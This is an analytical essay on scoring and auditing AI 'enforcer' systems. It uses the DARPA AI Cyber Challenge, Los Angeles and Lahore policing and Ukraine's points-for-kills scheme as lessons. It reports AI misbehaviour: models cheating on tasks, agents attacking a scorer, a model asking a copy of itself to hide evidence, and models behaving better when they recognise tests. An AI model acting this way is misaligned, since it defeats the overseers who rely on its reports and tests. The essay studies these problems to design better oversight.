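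Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks they couldn't complete. An enforcer that had to meet a removal target when no rogue programs were left would be in a similar position. But no one has tested this, and the agents at OpenAI were working on hacking tasks, which may have made a break-in a more obvious option.

### Can developers train models not to cheat?

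The remedies in Anthropic's study and the falling rate of cheating in AIDE² are reasons for optimism. But GPT-5.6 Sol, released months after Anthropic published those remedies, had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models in METR's comparison. Part of that rate may be due to the wording of the test's instructions, which METR thinks can affect how often a model cheats.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the disclosure reassuring, reasoning that a company able to catch these problems would probably catch more serious ones. It also approved of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on its written reasoning, since punishing bad intentions there could teach a model to conceal them. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication,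 though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI, because nobody can tell in advance when pursuing a measure will start to work against its purpose.

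A company could run into METR's problem even if it punished every case of cheating it found. Suppose it dropped each enforcer it caught falsifying a log and made new variants from the rest. The number of known cases would fall, but the remaining enforcers would include both honest ones and cheaters the staff had missed.

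## Can a scoring rule make false accusations cost enough?

A scoring rule can penalize false accusations enough, but the penalty is easy to set too low or too high. In a 2025 US government contest that ranked autonomous defensive systems by points, two error-prone teams lost only about a quarter of a point for each wrong submission, while a correct repair earned up to six. In Los Angeles, a much higher risk of punishment over complaints led police officers to make about 40% fewer arrests per crime.

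### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, organised the contest. Seven teams reached the final, each with a system that had to find and repair flaws in real open-source programs. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and repaired 43. The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

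A system could earn up to 2 points for proving that it had found a flaw, by submitting an input that made the program crash, and up to 6 for repairing one. Repairing code resembles removing a rogue AI because in both cases a system claims that something is dangerous and acts on that claim, which may be wrong.

The scoring rule appears in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). The organisers divided the work into challenges, each covering one program or one change to a program. They added up a system's points for a challenge and multiplied the total by

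1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost about one point in 10,000. If half its submissions were wrong, it lost 6% of its points, and if 60% were wrong, it lost 13%.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a system has ten correct repairs, worth 60 points, and ten guesses, each with a 20% chance of being right. If it submits them all, on average two of the guesses will be right and eight wrong. Its points rise to 72, its accuracy falls to 12 out of 20, and the multiplier is 1 − 0.4^4, or 0.974. The score is about 70, compared with 60 if it submits only the correct repairs.

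The multiplier takes back only 1.84 of the 12 points that the guesses earned, which is 0.23 for each wrong guess. A flat charge would have to be much higher. If a correct repair is worth V points, a guess has a chance p of being right, and each wrong guess costs c, then guessing pays when

pV > (1 − p)c

If V is 6 and p is 0.2, the break-even charge is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 points. The table compares the multiplier with three flat charges.

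| Extra guesses | Right | Wrong | Score with the multiplier | Charge of 1 | Charge of 1.5 | Charge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 70.2 | 64 | 60 | 56 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 77.2 | 68 | 60 | 52 |
| 30 | 6 | 24 | 83.6 | 72 | 60 | 48 |

With the multiplier, the score keeps rising even though accuracy has fallen to 40% after 30 guesses. With a penalty above 1.5, every batch of guesses lowers the score.

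The example leaves out several features of the contest. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, so the break-even penalty for a wrong guess at the deadline would be 0.75. A system's second repair of the same flaw counted as wrong. Correctly pairing a proof with a repair earned a bonus. No real challenge had more than eight planted flaws, so the chance of a correct guess would have dropped as fewer flaws remained.

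Another weakness of the multiplier is that the penalty depends on how much a system has already earned. A system with no points in a challenge can submit any number of wrong repairs and still have zero. A system with one correct repair loses 0.38 of a point for its first wrong repair and 0.81 for its second, but progressively less for each one after that, so the worst offenders have the least reason to stop. Similarly, the people who flooded curl with reports of imaginary flaws lost nothing when a report was rejected.

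### Why the organisers were lenient

DARPA wanted the multiplier to cancel any points a system might gain from inaccurate submissions and to discourage brute force. But the formula tolerated reasonable error rates so that teams could experiment, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the contest whose authors include organisers and finalists.

That was a sensible choice for a research contest because nobody was using the programs, so a bad repair only wasted some of the organisers' computing time. The owner of a network full of working software would have less reason to tolerate bad repairs.

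### How the organisers checked repairs

The checks on individual repairs were stricter than the multiplier. The organisers tested each repair against their own proofs and every valid proof that any team had submitted for the same flaw, so a system could not earn points by blocking only the attack it knew about.

Teams also had a reason to find fault with one another's work. *AIxCC finals*, by the finalist Trail of Bits, describes how its system submitted proofs that might defeat rivals' repairs. A hen in Muir's cages could get ahead by injuring a healthy bird, but a team could hurt its rivals only by exposing repairs that didn't work, because an attack counted only if it crashed the program.

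The organisers also ran tests to confirm that the repaired program still worked. A system that altered those tests to pass them scored nothing and lost accuracy. When several of a system's repairs overlapped, the organisers favoured narrow repairs over broad ones and counted the rest as wrong.

Another rule, headed "No Superman Defenses", banned unrealistic repairs that only hide a problem. DARPA's example is a double free, in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice. A system could stop the crash by deleting every instruction that releases memory, but then the program would never give any memory back. An enforcer could likewise guarantee that a server held no rogue AI by deleting everything on it.

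A repair that stopped the attack but failed the functionality tests scored nothing, yet it did not lower accuracy. DARPA reasoned that programmers normally revise their work after a failed test, and that some systems might be unable to run the tests themselves. Both points are fair, but an enforcer under the same rule could break harmless programs without penalty, which is the error its owner most needs to discourage.

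Even good tests miss some bad repairs. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws, with proofs, to two AI programming agents. Two people then reviewed every repair that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 repairs by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 26 of 57 by a simpler agent built for security work, which had also been part of Team Atlanta's system. Some repairs hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges.

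These checks may have been weaker than the contest's, which could use attacks from all seven teams. The experiment also shows why people skip careful review, since the two agents cost about $341 to run and the manual review took two person-weeks.

As in the threshold example, the charge also has to make up for errors that pass as successes. Suppose the tests accept a quarter of wrong repairs (a miscredit rate of 0.25) and a guess still has a 20% chance of being right. The expected value of a guess is then

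0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 6 − 0.75c) = 2.4 − 0.6c

and the break-even charge is 4 points instead of 1.5.

### What the teams did

The table gives each team's results from Zhang and colleagues. The last column is a calculation that replaces the multiplier with a flat penalty of 1.5 points for each wrong repair and ignores other kinds of error.

| Team | Repairs counted | Share correct | Points lost to the multiplier | Final score | Score with a flat charge |
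|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 84% | 0.4 | 392.8 | 384.2 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79% | 0.6 | 219.4 | 212.5 |
| Theori | 63 | 32% | 16.3 | 210.7 | 162.5 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23% | 13.5 | 153.7 | 98.2 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | 0.1 | 135.9 | 136.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75% | 0.3 | 105.0 | 103.8 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 7.7 |

Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse were the only teams whose systems submitted repairs for flaws they had not proved, and they had the three lowest accuracy rates. Based on interviews, Trail of Bits believed that Theori allowed itself up to two speculative repairs for each one backed by a proof. Even with the multiplier, a system with one sure repair in a challenge raises its expected score by adding two guesses, as long as each guess has a better than 8.5% chance of being right.

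Speculation probably doesn't explain most of the errors, though. According to Zhang and colleagues, Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's invalid repairs came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems generated many repairs at once without removing duplicates. Some of the "wrong" repairs may therefore have been correct but redundant, and the flat penalty would apply to those too. The teams would also have behaved differently if they had known that errors carried a larger penalty.

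The multiplier still affected the prizes. Without it, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220 and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million. A small penalty can decide a close race with large prizes, and a company that keeps only its top-ranked enforcer is running a similar race. But the multiplier made little difference between teams that were further apart. Fuzzing Brain got fewer than a quarter of its repairs right and still finished ahead of Shellphish, which got all of its repairs right. A flat penalty of 1.5 would have dropped Fuzzing Brain from fourth place to sixth.

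Much of Team Atlanta's lead came from the later stages, after the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori had stopped working, so accuracy wasn't the main reason it won.

Caution had drawbacks too. Shellphish's system waited at least an hour before submitting repairs and spent five minutes trying to break each one. It made no mistakes, but it earned 54 points for repairs, against Theori's 102. Team Atlanta disabled the submission of unproved repairs before the final. A member of 42-b3yond-6ug complains in *Two-year Recap*, written hours before the results, that the penalty for duplicate repairs led to "gamesmanship". The team built two extra components to avoid duplicates, so close to the deadline that they were very hard to test. It had the second-highest score for finding flaws but submitted hardly any repairs because of a bug in its submission system. The bug may have been unrelated to the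 new components.

### Points for clearing the innocent

In one part of the contest, the organisers sent the systems 13 reports of supposed flaws, five of them false, and asked whether each report was correct. A system earned up to one point for a right answer, whether it confirmed a real flaw or dismissed a false one. An enforcement count, by contrast, gives an enforcer no credit for correctly leaving a harmless program alone.

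The systems did not do especially well. The systems from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain confirmed a report only when they had supporting evidence, usually a matching proof, and never declared one false. Team Atlanta's still confirmed two false reports. 42-b3yond-6ug's system mainly used a language model to judge the reports and got ten of the 13 right, while Shellphish's got nine. A system that called every report correct would have got eight. With so few reports, the difference could easily be luck.

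The reward was also tiny, only one point compared with six for a repair. But the principle would suit enforcers. A company could give its variants a mixture of real and false alarms and reward them equally for confirming the real ones and dismissing the false ones.

### When Los Angeles police stopped making arrests

Penalizing wrongful actions can also discourage justified ones. In the late 1990s the public learned that an anti-gang squad in the Los Angeles Police Department's Rampart division had broken the law. In 1998 the department began automatically investigating every complaint against an officer. Complaints tripled between 1997 and 2000, and far more officers faced suspension or lost their jobs.

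In *Drive and Wave*, Prendergast (2021), the economist who warned against paying the same person to diagnose and cure a problem, examined what the officers did next. Between 1998 and 2002, arrests per reported crime fell by 40%. They fell by 29% for serious crimes, while drug arrests, which often depend on an officer noticing something and choosing to act, fell by 44% in three years. Officers called their new approach "drive and wave".

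In November 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, because the backlog had become unmanageable. Arrests per crime began to rise immediately and were back at their 1998 level by 2006, though the arrest rate for serious crimes had made up only half of its decline.

The department did not publicise the 2002 change, so a shift in public behaviour is unlikely to have caused the recovery. Arrests per crime barely moved in the areas policed by the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, some of which are surrounded by the city police's territory. Other agencies that made arrests in the city, such as the FBI, had no such swing either. This pattern is difficult to explain except by a change in how the city's officers worked.

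It is harder to say whether the public was worse off. Some of the missing arrests would probably have been unjustified. After the rules loosened, the use of force per crime rose by 35% and street stops by 70%, so the strict rules may have been preventing abuse. But homicides in the city rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002 and then fell by 30% over three years, while those in the sheriff's areas stayed flat and then rose. Prendergast thinks the complaint rules affected homicides, but he is cautious because the two areas had different trends beforehand.

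His model explains why honest officers might also withdraw. An officer who sees a crime can step in or drive on. If he steps in, the encounter may get out of hand, or investigators may wrongly conclude that he used illegal force. If he drives on, a victim may complain, but victims' complaints rarely led to punishment. In simplified notation, an officer who has no wish to use illegal force steps in only if

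g + vΔ ≥ esΔ

Here g is his gain from a likely arrest, minus the effort, and Δ is the penalty if a complaint succeeds. v is the chance that he is penalized for ignoring a crime, s is the chance that he is penalized after using illegal force, and e is the chance that a lawful encounter goes wrong or appears to.

With invented values of g = 2, Δ = 100, v = 0.01 and e = 0.1, the left side is 3. If s is 0.2, the right side is 2 and the officer steps in. If the department gets tougher and s rises to 0.5, the right side is 5 and he drives on. Weaker rules on force would make him step in again, but so would taking victims more seriously. If v rises to 0.04, the left side becomes 6, and he steps in even under the strict rules on force. Prendergast recommends this combination. He argues that the 1998 reform gave suspects more power over officers and did little for victims.

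Software has no career to protect, but selection could still produce an AI version of drive and wave. If the penalty for errors is so high that every active enforcer scores below zero, an enforcer that never removes anything will be selected, because it scores zero.

If a company penalized its enforcers for every complaint, a rogue AI could also file false complaints against whichever enforcer was best at catching it. Los Angeles officers believed that gang members were making false accusations to damage the officers' careers. The company should penalize enforcers only for errors it has confirmed.

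### Setting the charge

The owner can also use the break-even formula to set the charge for a false removal. The owner first chooses p, the lowest confidence at which an enforcer should remove something. If a correct removal earns V points, a charge of Vp / (1 − p) makes removals at any lower confidence lose points on average.

| Lowest confidence for a removal | Charge per wrong removal, if a correct one earns 1 point |
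|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The threshold example used the charge in the first row, 0.01. That charge might be reasonable if the enforcer only pauses a program for a minute and one missed rogue could cause a disaster, but it would be reckless if the enforcer deletes hospital records. Because the harm varies, the owner should set separate charges for different targets and actions.

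The owner can set the penalty for a wrong removal without knowing the base rate, because the penalty depends only on how bad a wrong removal is compared with how good a correct one is. The base rate determines which threshold scores best, but the owner can find that threshold from the ranking if they record errors accurately.

The contest also suggests that deducting a fixed number of points for each error works better than deducting a percentage of the points already earned, and that scores must be able to go below zero, or enforcers with no points left to lose will guess. Removals that break harmless software should also count as errors, even when they stop a real threat.

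To avoid the Los Angeles outcome, the owner can also charge m points for each rogue program that an enforcer misses. Acting then pays whenever the chance of being right is greater than

c / (c + V + m)

If the penalty for a false accusation (c) and the reward for a correct removal (V) are both 6, an enforcer should act only when it is more than 50% sure. Adding a penalty of 18 for each miss lowers that threshold to 20%. Raising the reward from 6 to 24 would have the same effect, so a company comparing variants on one network can adjust the reward instead of counting misses. If the variants work on different networks, the number of rogue programs each one missed affects the ranking, and the company can know that number only for cases it planted itself.

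## Can an AI enforcer's record be checked better than a soldier's?

Yes, in principle it can be checked much better. Engineers can show an AI enforcer the same case a thousand times to see whether it makes the same decision, while nobody could send a patrol back to the same rice field on the same night to see whether it would shoot again. The advantage is greatest for wrongful removals, which can leave evidence to examine. It is much smaller for missed threats, because rogue AI is rare and a miss leaves no record.

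### What software makes possible

The weakest argument for optimism is that an AI enforcer wants no promotion, medal or leave. The four rounds of selection in the threshold example needed no motive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days to influence a scorer even though they had no careers to protect.

Records are a better reason to think an AI enforcer can be checked more easily than a soldier. An enforcer can log, with almost no effort, what it examined, how suspicious it found each program and what it did next. Officers like O'Mera had only the figures that brigades chose to report.

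Engineers can also save a copy of each program before the enforcer deletes it. An investigator can then run the copy in isolation and restore the program if it proves harmless, whereas investigators in Colombia had to dig up a cemetery and could only identify the dead.

The most useful advantage may be that a company can test AI enforcers on a replay of the same events. It can record a month of activity on one network and run every variant on that recording, so that luck and easy postings distort the ranking less. It can also change one detail at a time, such as a program's name or owner, and see whether the enforcer still removes the program. The US Army could never find out whether a gunner would have fired if the people in the field had worn another colour.

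However, a recording can't hide or fight back when an enforcer moves against it, as a real rogue AI might, so replay tests an enforcer's judgement better than its ability to pursue.

### What makes rogue AI harder to check

Real cases are scarce. Suppose a company has five rogue incidents in a year and its enforcer catches all five. The enforcer's true hit rate could still be as low as 55%, since an enforcer with that rate would catch all five about one time in twenty.

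People also disagree about which agents went rogue, because that can depend on what the developer meant to permit. Experts still argue about the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same removals and report different precision. This is less of a problem with a soldier's record, because whether a dead man was a farmer is a question of fact, even if a court takes 20 years to answer it.

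Copying an AI enforcer makes each of its flaws more dangerous, because every copy shares them. A brigade commander with bad judgement harms the area his brigade covers, while other commanders make other mistakes. But if an update to a popular backup program made it copy files unusually fast, every copy of the enforcer might delete the program within the hour. Earlier tests would have given no warning, because the program copied files more slowly then.

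### Planted cases

A planted case is a test target whose true status the testers know and the enforcer doesn't. *The unintended consequences of accountability* (Ahmed, Latif and Vyborny, 2021) describes an experiment in Rajasthan, India, that tested police this way. Decoys went to police stations to report crimes, and the police registered only 48% of their reports. The threat of random decoy visits made officers register more, while placing community observers in the stations had no similar effect.

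Software needs no actors, so a company can afford far more tests. But it needs a great many to learn much about false removals. If an enforcer wrongly removes a share p of harmless programs, its chance of passing n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

An enforcer that makes no false removals in 10,000 harmless tests could still have an error rate as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. On a network with a million harmless instances, that rate would lead to 300 false removals.

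| Harmless tests, all passed | Highest error rate still plausible | False removals per million harmless instances |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Suppose the enforcer with 10,000 clean tests also catches 80 of the 100 rogue instances on the network. If its error rate is at the top of the range that is plausible given its perfect test record, 300 of its 380 removals are wrong, a precision of 21%.

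Testing many variants makes the problem worse. In the earlier example, a variant with a threshold of 3.5 wrongly removes about 233 harmless instances per million, so it has roughly a one in ten chance of passing all 10,000 tests. If a company tried 30 such variants, about three would pass by luck, and it would have to test those three again on new cases.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble the real network and differ from one another. A hundred thousand slight variations on the same hundred programs provide little more evidence than a hundred tests.

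### Enforcers that recognise a test

A planted case is a good test only if the enforcer treats it like a real one. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. Across a broad set of tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that they misbehaved less when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

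If an enforcer recognised 90% of the 10,000 planted cases as tests and took special care with them, only the other 1,000 would give any information about its normal conduct. The plausible number of false removals per million would then rise from 300 to 3,000. Testers can read the enforcer's reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but they will miss the cases where it doesn't mention this.

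Selection could produce this without intention to deceive. Variants that happen to be more cautious with artificial-looking programs will pass more tests, and the company will copy them.

Testers can make planted cases harder to spot by building them from real traffic and inserting them into the live network at random times. This is easy for harmless cases. A convincing rogue case would need to be dangerous, so testers would probably disable part of it, and the disabled part could reveal that the case was planted.

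### Auditing removals

In a random audit, investigators examine a sample of the enforcer's real removals. Suppose an enforcer removes 1,000 programs in a month, and investigators pick 100 of the saved copies at random and find that ten were harmless. The true share of false removals is then probably between about 6% and 17%, or 60 to 170 programs. The enforcer can't prepare for the audit, because investigators choose the cases after it has acted. If the audits find many more errors than the planted cases did, the planted cases were unrealistic or the enforcer recognised them.

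An audit's value depends partly on who made the records it uses. New York's police auditors, who checked reports already on file, had confirmed 11 cases of intentional misreporting since 2002. *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization* (Sparrow, 2015), a paper for police chiefs, describes a second kind of audit that the department began in 2010. Auditors took records of emergency calls, contacted the callers and compared their accounts with what officers had written down. These audits led to investigations of 71 commands in 2011 and 57 in 2012, and the department sought sanctions against 173 officers. The 11 cases and the 173 officers aren't directly comparable, since officers may have faced sanctions for carelessness as well as fraud. But unlike the old audits, the new ones could detect crimes that officers had never recorded.

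The call audits had gaps too. By 2013 they covered only robbery and burglary calls, and they missed anyone who had reported a crime in person at a station.

Audits of removals can't measure the hit rate, because the missed rogue programs are among those the enforcer left alone. If 20 of them remain among a million programs, auditors would have to examine about 139,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding even one. They could look mainly at the most suspicious programs, but would then miss rogue programs that looked ordinary.

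A company also shouldn't rank its auditors by how many errors they find, because that would repeat the body-count problem. An AI auditor trained only to catch more tampering would soon accuse the innocent, much as the small model trained by Wang and colleagues did.

### Appeals and restoration

Owners of deleted programs can find errors in cases that auditors don't sample. The company would notify each owner, keep the saved copy for a fixed period, have someone unconnected with the enforcer review any appeal, and restore the program if the appeal succeeded. It can also count each successful appeal as a confirmed error by the variant that deleted the program.

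Appeals will undercount errors because many owners won't notice a removal or won't bother to appeal. If an audit suggests 100 false removals in a month and owners win 20 appeals, about 80 errors went uncorrected. Restoring a program also can't undo the hours a hospital spent without its booking system. Storing rogue programs is dangerous too, since someone could release one by mistake or be tricked into restoring it. A hunter/killer AI fighting on strangers' machines would probably have nowhere safe to keep copies of the programs it deletes.

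Appeals also come only from people who think the enforcer did too much. The Becker Friedman Institute, summarising Prendergast's study of the Los Angeles police, recommends that reforms give victims as well as suspects a part in oversight. The equivalent for an AI enforcer would be to let people report rogue programs it ignored, and to give those reports the same independent review as appeals.

### Measuring what remains

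A company can also estimate how much rogue activity is left, rather than only count removals. Meta publishes both figures for hate speech on Facebook. It acted on 22.1 million pieces of hate speech in the third quarter of 2020 and 22.3 million a year later. Although that total barely changed, prevalence, the share of all content views that were views of hate speech, fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.03% over the same period.

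Meta estimates the prevalence of hate speech by having reviewers examine a sample of views, so a post that a million people see counts for far more than one that nobody reads. Meta also defines hate speech and runs the measurement itself, so changing the definition could also change the figure.

Rogue AI would be harder to sample than hate speech. If hate speech accounts for 3 in every 10,000 views, a sample of 100,000 views contains about 30 of them. If 20 rogue programs were left in a million, a sample of 100,000 programs would contain about two, and could contain none or five by chance.

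Outside records can help check an enforcer's count. Sparrow notes that crime in the United States is generally two to three times as common as police figures indicate, which researchers know from surveys of the public. Hospitals see some of the victims who never call the police, including many of the 31% of people injured in armed attacks between 2006 and 2010 whose cases went unreported. Unexplained cloud computing bills might similarly reveal unreported cases of rogue AI.

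An estimate of what remains after enforcement must be protected from interference by people it could embarrass, as Westmoreland's figures for enemy strength showed. Because the estimate covers a whole network, a company could use it to compare AI variants only if each variant ran on a separate network.

### Separating diagnosis from cure

Prendergast's rule is that people who both diagnose a problem and cure it should not be paid by results. Consider a mechanic who decides whether a car needs new brakes and earns a commission on each set he fits. The customer leaves with good brakes either way and never learns whether the old ones were sound. The commission makes the mechanic fit more brakes, and the easiest way to do that is to condemn more old ones. It would do much less harm if another mechanic made the decision.

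A network usually runs smoothly after a program is deleted, whether or not the program was rogue, so smooth running doesn't show that the deletion was justified. A company could therefore use one system to decide which programs are rogue and another to remove them. It would score the first on planted cases and audits, giving equal attention to wrong accusations and misses, and the second on how cleanly it removed programs, not how many it removed.

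The separation helps only if the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly flags 1% of harmless programs, and the second removes a program only if both flag it. Among 999,900 harmless programs, the first flags about 10,000. The second would remove about 100 of those if its errors are independent of the first's, but all 10,000 if it is a copy of the first. Two systems built on the same model would fall in between.

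Requiring a second opinion also takes time and reduces the number of rogue programs caught. If each system independently recognises 90% of rogue programs, both will recognise only 81%. The enforcer could pause a suspect program immediately and delete it only after confirmation, which would at least stop it from spreading in the meantime.

Choosing who supervises the enforcer involves a similar difficulty. Prendergast argues in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* that overseers inside a public agency tend to be biased against the people it serves, while outside overseers can make employees so afraid of investigation that they stop doing their jobs. That fear was the problem in Los Angeles. An owner who sells enforcement services would be more likely to have the insiders' bias.

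### Police stations in Lahore

CompStat gave police commanders more data and put them under more pressure at the same time, so it is hard to tell what effect each had. Ahmed and colleagues separated the two effects in Lahore, Pakistan, a district of 11 million people with 83 police stations.

Politicians in the ruling party can influence officers' postings, and senior officials judged police by the number of registered crimes. The researchers measured political pressure by the ruling party's share of the vote in each police station's area. The 2018 election brought a different party to power, so pressure rose in some places and fell in others.

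Where pressure rose by an average amount, stations registered 6% fewer crimes. (A second version of the estimate implies about 4%.) Several details suggest that officers were hiding crimes rather than preventing them:

- A given report from a citizen became less likely to lead to a registered crime.
- Police didn't respond any faster, and stations had no more staff.
- Recorded minor property crimes fell while reports of lost property rose, as would happen if officers wrote up a mugging as a lost wallet.
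- The effect came mainly from officers whom the current government had promoted.

The police had meanwhile introduced a new database, at different times in different stations. Before the change, a uniformed clerk, usually two ranks below the head of the station, wrote each citizen's report in a paper logbook, which senior officers had to visit the station to read. Afterwards, a civilian receptionist entered the report in a computer system, where senior officers could see it immediately. The receptionist was outside the police hierarchy and had no promotion to lose. The citizen received a printed receipt with a tracking number.

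Registered crimes rose by about a third after stations adopted the database, and had shown no sign of rising before. Six months later the effect of political pressure was less than half as large, although that estimate is imprecise and could be due to chance. Both the harm from pressure and the benefit from the database appeared greatest in the poorest neighbourhoods, possibly because richer residents could already insist that police take their reports seriously.

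Even with the database, police left 74% of reported violent crimes and 67% of non-violent ones unregistered. Some of the rise in registration may have come from easier paperwork rather than officers' fear of being caught, and the study can't fully separate the two.

An AI enforcer's record could be checked against one kept by a separate system, which the company doesn't choose based on how many programs it removes. This system could record every program that starts or stops, before the enforcer touches it, and send the owner a receipt. The enforcer would then have to explain each disappearance, and a deleted log entry would show up as a mismatch between the two records.

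### Choosing the measures

Sparrow compares a police department to a Boeing 737. The pilot has at least 50 kinds of information and combines at least seven of them to tell whether the plane is about to stall. None of the dials measures the pilot's performance. Police chiefs, by contrast, often pick one or two figures and decide in advance whether those figures should go up or down.

In one of Sparrow's invented scenarios, calls about domestic violence rise sharply, related killings fall by a third, and a smaller share of prosecutions end in conviction. Sparrow thinks this could be the start of a successful campaign that has persuaded more victims to call, even though the department is failing by the usual indicators. A jump in an AI enforcer's removals is just as ambiguous. It might come from an attack, a lower threshold or a better detector, and staff would need the audits, appeals and planted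 cases to tell which.

Bratton defended CompStat by comparing policing with business. Following the public management scholar Mark Moore, Sparrow argues that a fall in crime is closer to a company's revenue than its profit, because the police spend money and use force to achieve it. Arrests belong on the cost side. An enforcer's score likewise counts each harmless program removed as a cost.

Sparrow would still allow an enforcement drive against a specific pattern of crime if the department had first studied the problem and considered other methods. He would also require that every individual act be justified and that managers watch for side effects and stop the drive in time. Under those conditions, a company might reasonably ask its enforcers for more removals during an outbreak of a known rogue program.

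*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) focuses on how to stop people from gaming a measure. Some of its suggestions would work better on software than on people, because their main drawback is that people find them unfair or discouraging.

| Method | Drawbacks with people | With AI enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the measure secret | People work it out from who gets rewarded | Prevents deliberate gaming but doesn't stop selection |
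| Set the weights afterwards | Feels unfair, delays feedback, and the person choosing can be biased | The company can replay old cases under new weights |
| Choose the weights at random | Feels unfair and weakens motivation | No single habit wins every round |
| Set a pass mark instead of rewarding the highest score | People may relax once they reach it | Removes the advantage of ever lower thresholds |
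| Use human judgement | Costs time and rewards flattery | People can review only a small share of cases |

A pass mark deals with selection more directly than secrecy does. The company could keep every variant that catches enough planted rogue programs and makes few enough errors, then choose among them at random. Removing far more programs than necessary would not improve a variant's chance of being chosen.

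Manheim warns that limits can become targets. Rules on the maximum hours airline crews may work gave airlines a figure to aim for, and crews may now work more than they did before anyone measured their hours. He also points out that adding measures does little if they share a weakness. For example, testing pupils in more subjects won't help if they cheat on tests. Similarly, if a company calculates five measures from the enforcer's own logs, corrupting those logs can distort all five.

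### Points for verified kills in Ukraine

Ukraine has the best-documented kill count. According to Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, the government launched the scheme, known as e-points, in late 2024. Drone units earn points for hitting Russian targets if they provide video proof, and they spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace.

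The scheme recorded 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 confirmed kills in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). By April 2026, 95% of Ukraine's drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two videos that a unit submitted for one kill. In the first, a soldier throws his hands above his head and begins to run before the picture cuts out. The second, from a surveillance drone, shows his body in a field and zooms in on his face. Such footage is far stronger evidence than a radar screen or a grave count, and it makes inventing kills much harder.

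But video proof of the soldier's death doesn't settle whether his raised hands were an attempt to surrender or a reflex. Colombia's courts also had to decide whether the dead were legitimate targets, long after the army had confirmed the deaths. Similarly, an enforcer's log could prove that it removed a program without showing that the program was rogue.

Ukraine's government can change what its units aim for by changing the points they earn. NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* lists 12 points for killing a soldier and 8 for wounding one. In a 2025 opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a commander called Condor said that a tank was by then worth only 8 points, while a drone pilot was worth 25. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, told the BBC that "when we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes".

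Fedorov was defending his own programme and gave no figures, but his claim fits the Colombian evidence that soldiers respond to what commanders reward. If he is right, a badly chosen value could change behaviour just as quickly. The four extra points for a death give a unit a reason to attack a wounded man again, which may be a war crime if he can no longer fight. The incentive alone doesn't show that any unit has done this.

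Press criticism has focused on whether points and leaderboards turn killing into a game. BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* raises the question in its headline, and the Inquirer's 2026 article likens the scheme to a first-person shooter. The scheme also has a selection problem. High-scoring units get more drones, which help them score again, so a unit on a busy part of the front can pull ahead of an equally skilled one in a quiet sector.

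Ukraine has since expanded the kinds of work it rewards. UNN reports that units began earning points for reconnaissance and ground-robot missions, and later for sniping and small-scale air defence. Rewarding reconnaissance gives units some credit for slower work that a kill count would leave out.

Fedorov told the BBC that the scheme was primarily a way to get good data about the war. Askonas favoured a secret count, but Ukraine uses the same figures as both information and currency, so the scheme depends heavily on the people who review the videos. In April 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026) listed video verification among the parts of the scheme that its developers were still working on.
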